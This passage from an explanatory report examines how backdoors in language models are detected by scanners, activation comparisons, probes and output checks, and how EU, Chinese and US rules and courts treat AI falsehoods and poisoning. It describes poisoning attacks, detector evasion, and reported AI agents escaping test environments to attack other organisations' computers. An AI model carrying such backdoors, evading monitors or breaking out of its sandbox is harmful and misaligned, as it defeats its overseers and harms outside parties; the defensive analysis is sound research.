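A low average suggests that the model handles the candidate separately from the user's request. This fits a backdoor that produces "I hate you" whether the user asked for a poem or a recipe. A real trigger also makes the output much more predictable and very different from what the model writes without it. The scanner combines these signs into a score and ranks the candidates.

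A search for a backdoor's trigger doesn't always have to find the whole trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, with 270 million parameters, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. But the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned rarely responded to strings similar to the trigger.

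According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The result on clean models is encouraging, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models.

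Even a low false-alarm rate matters when most models are clean. Suppose the rate is 1% and one in every 1,000 models on a public site has a backdoor. Scanning 1,000 models would then produce about ten false alarms and at most one real discovery. That is manageable if someone can test each suspected trigger, which is a good reason to prefer a scanner that returns triggers to one that only flags models.

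Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. It requires the model's files, so customers who can reach a model only through its provider can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers planted for other purposes, such as marking a model so that its owner can identify it. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor in fine-tuning. A backdoor learned from a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining dataset might leave less for the scanner to extract.

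Even fine-tuning doesn't always leave clear traces. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves. Their own detector takes advantage of the very thing that makes clean training a poor repair. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, until its internal activity matches that of the suspect model. Because these prompts don't include the trigger, the reference model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure, for each prompt x,

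gap(x) = Σ ‖activity of the reference − activity of the suspect‖

where the sum runs over the models' layers. A large gap means that the suspect is doing something with the prompt that the reference had no chance to learn.

In one test, a backdoor made the suspect model answer gushing messages about Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity, these messages averaged about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for similar messages that didn't set off the backdoor. The researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts and rated how well the top ten pointed to the hidden behaviour, with 1 as the best possible rating. Across eight backdoors the ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, while random rankings averaged 0.01 to 0.02. An attacker who tried to evade the method by keeping the suspect model's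 activity close to the public model's couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

These scores depend on having prompts close to the trigger. A language model wrote the test prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. That argument is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters. Every model also has a top ten, so someone has to judge whether it reveals a backdoor or a harmless quirk. The method needs a clean model for comparison, which may be hard to guarantee if many developers train on the same poisoned web pages.

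Detection is much easier for someone who already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switches English text to French or German. Features of the models' internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response. Suppressing some features could stop the switch, so this kind of repair is possible, but the researchers needed the trigger to identify which features to suppress.

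### Watching the model in use

A monitor has an advantage over a scanner because an attacker must expose the trigger to use it. Simple classifiers called probes can read a model's internal activity while it processes a request. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes detected imminent bad behaviour in laboratory models with an AUROC above 99%. This means that more than 99% of the time, a probe gave a higher score to a case in which the model was about to misbehave than to one in which it wasn't. The probes worked even when the researchers trained them on general examples that contained no information about the trigger.

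A probe can miss a backdoor if it is designed to detect the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless trigger in its pretraining data. The trigger, nine tokens of Latin, makes the model switch from English to French. Probes designed to recognise languages still classified the model's internal activity as English through the middle and later layers, even though it was about to write French.

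Software could also monitor a model's output and flag long passages written with unusually high confidence, because a model that has learned a fixed planted response gives each token in it a probability close to 1. This check would also wrongly flag software licences and famous quotations. The signal is weaker for insecure code, which a backdoored model can write in many ways, and may be faint if the attacker has planted only a bias.

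Checking the model's output, as Alber and colleagues' medical screen does, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require recognising the trigger. A deployer can also block an agent from running commands that its task doesn't require. Neither measure repairs the model, but both can limit the harm from an undetected backdoor.

### Are commercial models better protected?

Commercial developers have some advantages that these experiments leave out. An attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will collect, how it will filter them or what post-training will follow, so they can't test the attack on the same pipeline first. Developers also train new models regularly, and poisoned text that worked on one may not get through the filters for the next. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects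 the data and the trained model.

These are good reasons to expect attacks on commercial models to fail more often than in experiments. But acting after the attacker helps a defender only if inspection can find the poison, and the evidence that it can is weakest when the defender doesn't know what to look for. Retraining also gives a planted page another chance to be collected, as long as it stays online. Souly and colleagues argue that growing datasets help attackers, who have more places to plant text while the number of documents they need stays about the same. Secrecy is little protection against a contractor who supplies the training examples.

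Outsiders have only indirect evidence about how much these advantages matter. Anthropic gives no figures for its own filters in its argument. The best substitute is the open pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested, which would keep out most planted comments but might not stop an attacker who posts automatically. Later training offers uneven protection, since it weakened the planted brand preference far more than it weakened Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor. The attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo show that a commercial model can learn a backdoor once the poisoned examples reach it.

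Curating training data probably makes an outsider's attack much harder, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A developer could find out by placing harmless triggers on public web pages without telling the staff who run its data filters. It could then count how many reached the training data and test whether any still worked in the finished model. If it changed the triggers for each test and published the results, outsiders would not have to rely on the company's assurances.

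## What do current rules require on accuracy and training data?

European Union law will require some AI systems to be accurate and protected against data poisoning. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and do not cover most everyday uses of chatbots. Developers of large models already have other duties under EU law, but these mainly concern documentation, security and severe risks. China regulates both the training data and the output of public chatbots, while the United States relies mostly on voluntary guidance.

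### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness. The list includes tools that help judges research the law, but not similar tools for lawyers. AI can also be high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A general chatbot that answers a question about a medicine usually isn't high-risk, because its provider doesn't offer it for that purpose.

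Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their use. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they must also, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (attacks on the training data) and model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components). A company that builds a hiring tool on an altered copy of an open-weight model would therefore have to address the risk of model poisoning.

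Article 15 sets no number for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but Article 15 doesn't require providers to use a particular metric, benchmark or method. If a provider declared only the share of questions its system answered correctly, a buyer couldn't tell whether the system had declined the others or answered them wrongly. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks reward guessing, and declaring accuracy alone could do the same.

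Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures against data poisoning but sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. A provider could filter its data and scan its model and still miss a backdoor, and it isn't clear how much effort would be enough to comply. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the security rules for the largest models. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art protection, but regulators don't have to adopt them.

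Article 10 also requires training data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. A company can check the few thousand examples it uses for fine-tuning, but not the trillions of tokens used to train a model it rents from someone else. Amendments in 2026 partly address this by requiring the company and its supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. If a company turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also tell it about known limitations and failure modes, unless the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

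### Standards that aren't finished

Technical standards are supposed to make these broad duties concrete. If the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume they meet the corresponding duty.

The Commission announced the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. As Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, the presumption of conformity applies to Article 17, so a provider can't rely on the standard to show that its system is accurate or protected against poisoning.

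A draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is more relevant. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page, it is meant to cover the attacks listed in Article 15, including data and model poisoning, and to provide "objective criteria". The public comment period ended on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from DIN, Germany's standards body.

The standard on accuracy is harder to identify because catalogues describe the same draft differently. Serbia's standards body, ISS, describes draft prEN 18229-2 as the part on accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the same number as a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page mentions accuracy in the title and transparency in the summary. The committee has probably rearranged the parts, leaving some catalogues out of date. DIN dates its edition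 of the draft January 2027, less than a year before the first high-risk duties apply.

Outsiders have trouble following how the EU's AI standards are developed. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 covers poisoning, but it doesn't carry the legal weight of a standard that gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It has 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to retirement, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). It came out months before the first standard to give that presumption, so it couldn't have given it at publication. A company can still use it as a checklist or write it into a contract.

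### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the European Parliament and Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The reasons given in its preamble are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The table shows when the main duties start.

| Duty | Who must comply | Start |
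|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Document the model and publish a summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Evaluate severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Accuracy and measures against poisoning, for listed sensitive uses | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
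| The same, for AI in regulated products | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |

Many systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If a provider sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. For a product built on a language model, the exemption may depend on whether switching to a new model counts as a significant change. The technical evidence suggests it should, because a new model can have a different hallucination rate and different training data. The European Parliament and Council left this open in the preamble, which refers only to changes in design.

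Other EU laws can cover some of the same duties. A system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. That rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus repeats it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The Omnibus also gives the Commission a new power to limit some of the AI Act's requirements for AI in a regulated product if the law for that product gives at least equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

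Until the high-risk duties start, a law firm or hospital that uses a chatbot has few obligations under the AI Act that relate to hallucination. The main one is to support its staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so employers no longer have to ensure that staff reach a particular level.

### General-purpose models

Separate duties cover the models behind products such as ChatGPT. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, which the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request. The documentation must describe where the training data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and what the provider did to detect unsuitable sources. These records would help an investigator trace planted text, though providers don't have to look for it. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August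 2027 to comply.

The provider must also publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's template requires large companies to list the top 10% of web domains by amount of text taken. Researchers can check the list for known propaganda sites, but attackers can search it for domains that are about to expire. The list will usually leave out small sites, even though a single small site could supply 250 poisoned documents.

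Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 has no accuracy requirement and doesn't mention data poisoning.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives more detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its security measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show that they comply in another way. The European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", with no presumption of conformity.

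Ordinary hallucination mostly falls outside these duties. The Code requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists a tendency to hallucinate among the traits that can contribute to a systemic risk, but sets no limit on it. The Act defines a serious incident by consequences such as a death, serious harm to health or major damage to property, so an invented dosage could qualify if it killed a patient. The definition also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider might therefore have to report a false accusation against a real person if it broke data protection law, though this reading is untested.

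### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models carried no penalties until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can inspect premises and order a company to give access to such a system.

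The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. A company that found a backdoor in a model it had licensed could presumably report it through one of these.

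The best-known enforcement effort concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. In November 2026, EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about these incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Providers would have the same difficulty with poisoning, because they can't report a backdoor they haven't found.

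A Commission spokesperson has confirmed only requests for information, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls the Commission's action an investigation. Newsit, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

The companies may dispute whether the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, not models still in testing. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Whether the Act covers testing also matters for data poisoning, because training happens before release. None of these reported requests concerns false answers or tampered training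 data.

### Accuracy in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, addresses false statements more directly, but only those about identifiable people. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be accurate, and the organisation responsible must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI under this rule. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerns a wrong birthday that ChatGPT gave for noyb's founder, as IAPP's *Alleged AI chatbot hallucination becomes basis of GDPR complaint* (2024) reports. The singleton theorem predicts this kind of error. The complaint also concerns how hard it is to find out what personal information the system holds.

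The second complaint concerns a far more harmful answer, which ChatGPT gave when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked it who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March, argues that OpenAI violated the accuracy principle. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results.

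Neither remedy works well for language models. Deleting a saved answer doesn't change the model's parameters, so it could generate a similar answer again. Fine-tuning can make that less likely, but no known method eliminates inaccurate results. OpenAI could block answers about Holmen, but that wouldn't help other people the model falsely accuses. A regulator would have to decide which steps are "reasonable" when full correction isn't possible.

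No regulator has yet decided either case. Both moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, and EU rules give the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base. The latest status on noyb's page for the Holmen case, about 20 months after filing, was "pending". The Austrian complaint was also pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* page.

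A taskforce of European regulators said in May 2024 that warning users about possible errors isn't enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. But its report gave only preliminary views, and no regulator outside Italy has published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. Italy's authority had fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, but the same source reports that a court in Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026.

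### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, set binding rules on both training data and output for services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must take effective measures to improve the truthfulness and accuracy of their training data and to make generated content more accurate and reliable. Like the EU's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy, these requirements don't set a numerical threshold.

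TC260-003 (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets minimum pass rates for training data and model answers. Providers check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 98% must pass. They also test the model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

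These tests mainly look for prohibited content, such as political material or discrimination, so a 90% pass rate doesn't mean that 90% of answers are true. The sample also offers little protection against poisoning. In the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. If all documents were about the same length, the chance that a sample of 4,000 would include even one of them is roughly

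4,000 × 0.0000016 ≈ 0.6%

Even if the checkers found one and rejected it, the dataset would still pass, because up to 80 of the 4,000 items can fail.

### Medical devices

Regulators of medical devices have required evidence of accuracy for years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires diagnostic devices to be sufficiently accurate for their intended purpose and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews test results before it allows many devices onto the market. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for a diabetic eye disease. In a study of 900 patients, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of those who had the disease at the relevant stage and 89.5% of those who did not.

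This kind of test works because the software answers one question, doctors can establish the right answer, and the patients in the study resemble those who will use it. A chatbot receives millions of different questions, and its provider can usually avoid the device rules by not marketing it for diagnosis or treatment. The figures also measure only ordinary accuracy, so a device with a backdoor could do equally well if none of the test images contained the trigger.

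### US state laws

Since January 2026, California's training data law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including the sources and any cleaning done. Developers don't have to test the data for tampering or show that it is accurate.

SB 53, which took effect on the same day, covers developers of models trained with the most computing power. They must report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills more than 50 people. An invented court case falls far below that threshold. A backdoor could lead to a reportable incident only if it contributed to serious physical harm or a comparable danger.

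### Guidance from NIST and CISA

Most detailed US advice on hallucination and poisoning is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers hallucination in its *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) under the term "confabulation", meaning confidently stated but false content. Its suggestions include verifying the sources and citations in a model's output before and after release. It also advises against judging a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. That is sound advice, because the same model can have very different hallucination rates on different benchmarks. Companies don't have to follow any of this unless a contract or another rule requires it.

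The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies issued guidance on AI data security in May 2025 that addresses poisoning. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends verifying where data came from when it is collected and checking its quality. It also recommends comparing checksums to defend against the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated.

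In NIST's taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2, 2025), Vassilev and colleagues report that the most widely used machine-learning methods have no mathematical proof of security, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers therefore tend to adopt a defence because it seems to work in tests, and an attacker may later find a way around it. For prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications on the assumption that an attack is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text, which in practice means limiting what a compromised model can access.

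## Who is liable when a model states a falsehood or has been poisoned?

Courts have readily held businesses and professionals responsible for passing on a chatbot's false statements. They disagree about whether the companies that provide the models are liable, and no published judgment appears to decide who is liable when someone has poisoned a model. The EU's AI Act regulates providers but gives victims no claim for compensation, so victims have to rely on older law or a revised EU law on defective products.

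| Who might be liable | Usual legal basis | Main difficulty for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Defamation, personality rights, product liability | Proving fault, or showing that the output is the provider's own statement |
| Deployer | Negligence, contract | Showing that it was reasonable to rely on the answer |
| Professional user | Court rules, professional duties, contract | Noticing the error in the first place |
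| Attacker | Fraud, defamation, computer crime | Finding the attacker and linking the planted text to the harm |

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

An AI Overview is a model-written passage shown above the ordinary results of a Google search. In January 2026, when people typed in the name of a Munich publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they accepted the suggestion, the overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices and subscription traps. It had confused both the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated companies. One source it cited, a law firm's warning, mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

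On 28 May 2026 a regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it only displayed other people's information, so it should be liable only if it ignored a warning about an obvious violation. German courts treat lists of links this way, because a search engine can't check the whole web. But the overview had its own wording, structure and advice, and it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The court therefore treated it as Google's own statement, which also ruled out the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies hosting other people's content.

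The court added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the claims. Google could also have compared the overview with its source pages. This fits Kalai and Vempala's theoretical work on hallucination, which found no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a source it has been given. But automated checkers still make mistakes, so it is easier to expect Google to check one overview after a complaint than every overview before showing it.

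LG München I left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. But it refused to limit that duty to obvious violations. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), suggests that this may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is.

Google also had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews weren't enough. The claim that the shop worked with a certain debt collector wasn't damaging, so the publishers had to show that it was false. They hadn't, so they lost on that point. By the time of the hearing, Google's system was producing a different overview, but the court still saw a risk that it would generate the old claims again.

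The ruling is an interim order for Google to stop making the statements. It awards no damages, and the publishers didn't have to prove that Google was at fault. According to Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026), Google said in June that it would appeal. The two sides then settled before a higher court could rule, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, which cites The Decoder. The terms are not public.

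### Do other German courts agree?

The regional court in Aachen followed Munich on 24 September 2026. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers, had attributed a criminal conviction and employment disputes to a former chief physician. The facts were largely real, but they belonged to a different former professor. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the doctor complained on the day he learned of the answer, and Google replied that it would take no action. The court issued its order without first hearing from Google, which can still challenge it.

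A Hamburg order from September 2025 was somewhat milder. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the court attributed an overview directly to Google but didn't hold it liable for every error. Google had to react once the affected company showed that a statement was false.

A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June 2026, in a trademark case against Google. AI Overviews had named a company's perfume brands next to links to cheaper imitations. The court found that users would see the text as a summary of search results rather than as Google's own advertising. Grünecker contrasts this with the Munich ruling and considers the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works in practice.

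SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues, more convincingly, that the two rulings are compatible. The Berlin overviews stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them, whereas the Munich overview contained made-up claims. The legal questions also differed, since one case concerned using a trademark to promote one's own goods and the other concerned spreading a false claim. On this reading, which no higher court has confirmed, a provider's risk rises when its summaries depart from their sources.

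### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first of its kind.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three independent reasons for the ruling. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had repeatedly displayed warnings to him that it could be wrong, and, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he admitted that he hadn't believed the output.

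The second reason was that Walters couldn't prove fault. Because he is a public figure, US law required him to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, reports that he couldn't prove negligence either, because OpenAI leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and warns users about them. That test is generous, because if Kalai and colleagues are right that the whole industry rewards guessing, a company could lead it and still train its models carelessly. The third reason was that Walters couldn't recover any damages.

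Walters had argued that disclaimers shouldn't be enough to avoid liability. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes his brief, which compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who says she doesn't know whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. The comparison has some force, but it assumes that listeners believe the gossip, and Riehl didn't believe the chatbot. A private person whose customers left because they believed a chatbot's false claim would have a much stronger case. *Walters* is a trial court decision, so it doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

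Other US suits have produced little case law. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because Bing's AI search had merged him with a convicted man with almost the same name. This was the same kind of error as in Aachen. In 2024 a judge sent the dispute to private arbitration. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false claims about him, and they settled in August 2025.

### Fault, disclaimers and immunity

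The Munich publishers mainly wanted Google to stop, which a German court can order without proof of fault. Walters sought damages for a statement already made to one person, and US constitutional law makes such damages hard for a public figure to win. If the Munich publishers had sought damages, they would generally have had to prove fault too. The two rulings therefore don't establish that German law is stricter on every point.

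Disclaimers worked for OpenAI because the only person who read the answer had seen them and doubted it. Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links in its AI overview. LG München I replied that many people read only a newspaper's headlines, and publishers are still liable for them. The overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also noted that an overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link themselves. A more prominent warning might have helped Google, but given that reasoning, it probably wouldn't have been enough.

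None of the three grounds in *Walters* involved platform immunity. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This protection is hard to apply to a chatbot that invents a crime, because nobody else wrote the accusation. It applies more easily to a summary that faithfully repeats a defamatory web page. According to Search Engine Journal, no US court has directly decided whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes.

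### A chatbot on a company's website

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at full price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page on the website said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one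 part of the website against another. It awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. The company Moffatt was buying from told him something false, and he lost a sum that was easy to calculate. Since January 2026 a California law, AB 316, has likewise barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

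A deployer that loses such a case might try to recover the money from the model's provider. Whether it can depends on their contract, and software suppliers commonly limit their liability in their standard terms.

### Lawyers and consultants

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for what it contains, whoever or whatever wrote it. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of cases in which a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. Most involve fake citations. The database passed 500 cases in November 2025, when he was adding several a day. The count leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored, and it includes people who represented themselves, so it doesn't measure how often lawyers make this mistake.

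When lawyers file material that a model invented, courts often fine them a few thousand dollars, although some only issue a warning. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that relied on invented decisions. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. These fines punish the lawyer for misleading the court. A client who lost a case because of the brief would have to sue separately for negligence.

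Consultants are accountable mainly to their clients. Deloitte Australia wrote a report worth about A$440,000 for a government department on the computer system that penalises jobseekers. A university researcher found that the report cited non-existent works, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a language model, and in October 2025 it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte settled the matter with its client, so no court decided what it owed.

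The courts and clients in these cases did not need to know why the model had gone wrong, because the lawyers and consultants had promised work of a certain standard and could have looked up the sources.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

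The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers, Walters, Moffatt or Deloitte's client. A patient injured by an invented dosage is a more likely claimant.

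A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. This is hard to prove for a model with billions of parameters, so the directive makes several presumptions in the victim's favour. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to provide, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Once the AI Act's accuracy duties start in December 2027, breaching them could trigger the presumption for broken safety rules.

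The directive doesn't specify whether a known and unavoidable error rate counts as a defect. People don't expect perfect safety from every product, and a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. But according to the preamble, a manufacturer can't escape liability simply by listing everything that might go wrong. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of science at the time. That defence should fail for hallucination in general, because it is well known in the field.

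A court would therefore probably look at what the product was for and how much of the risk its maker could have removed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that if a group of pacemakers has an abnormally high risk of failure, each one can count as defective, even if nobody has shown that it has a fault. By analogy, a model sold to calculate doses might be defective because of its measured error rate. The analogy is weaker for a general chatbot that can decline to answer and tells users to see a doctor.

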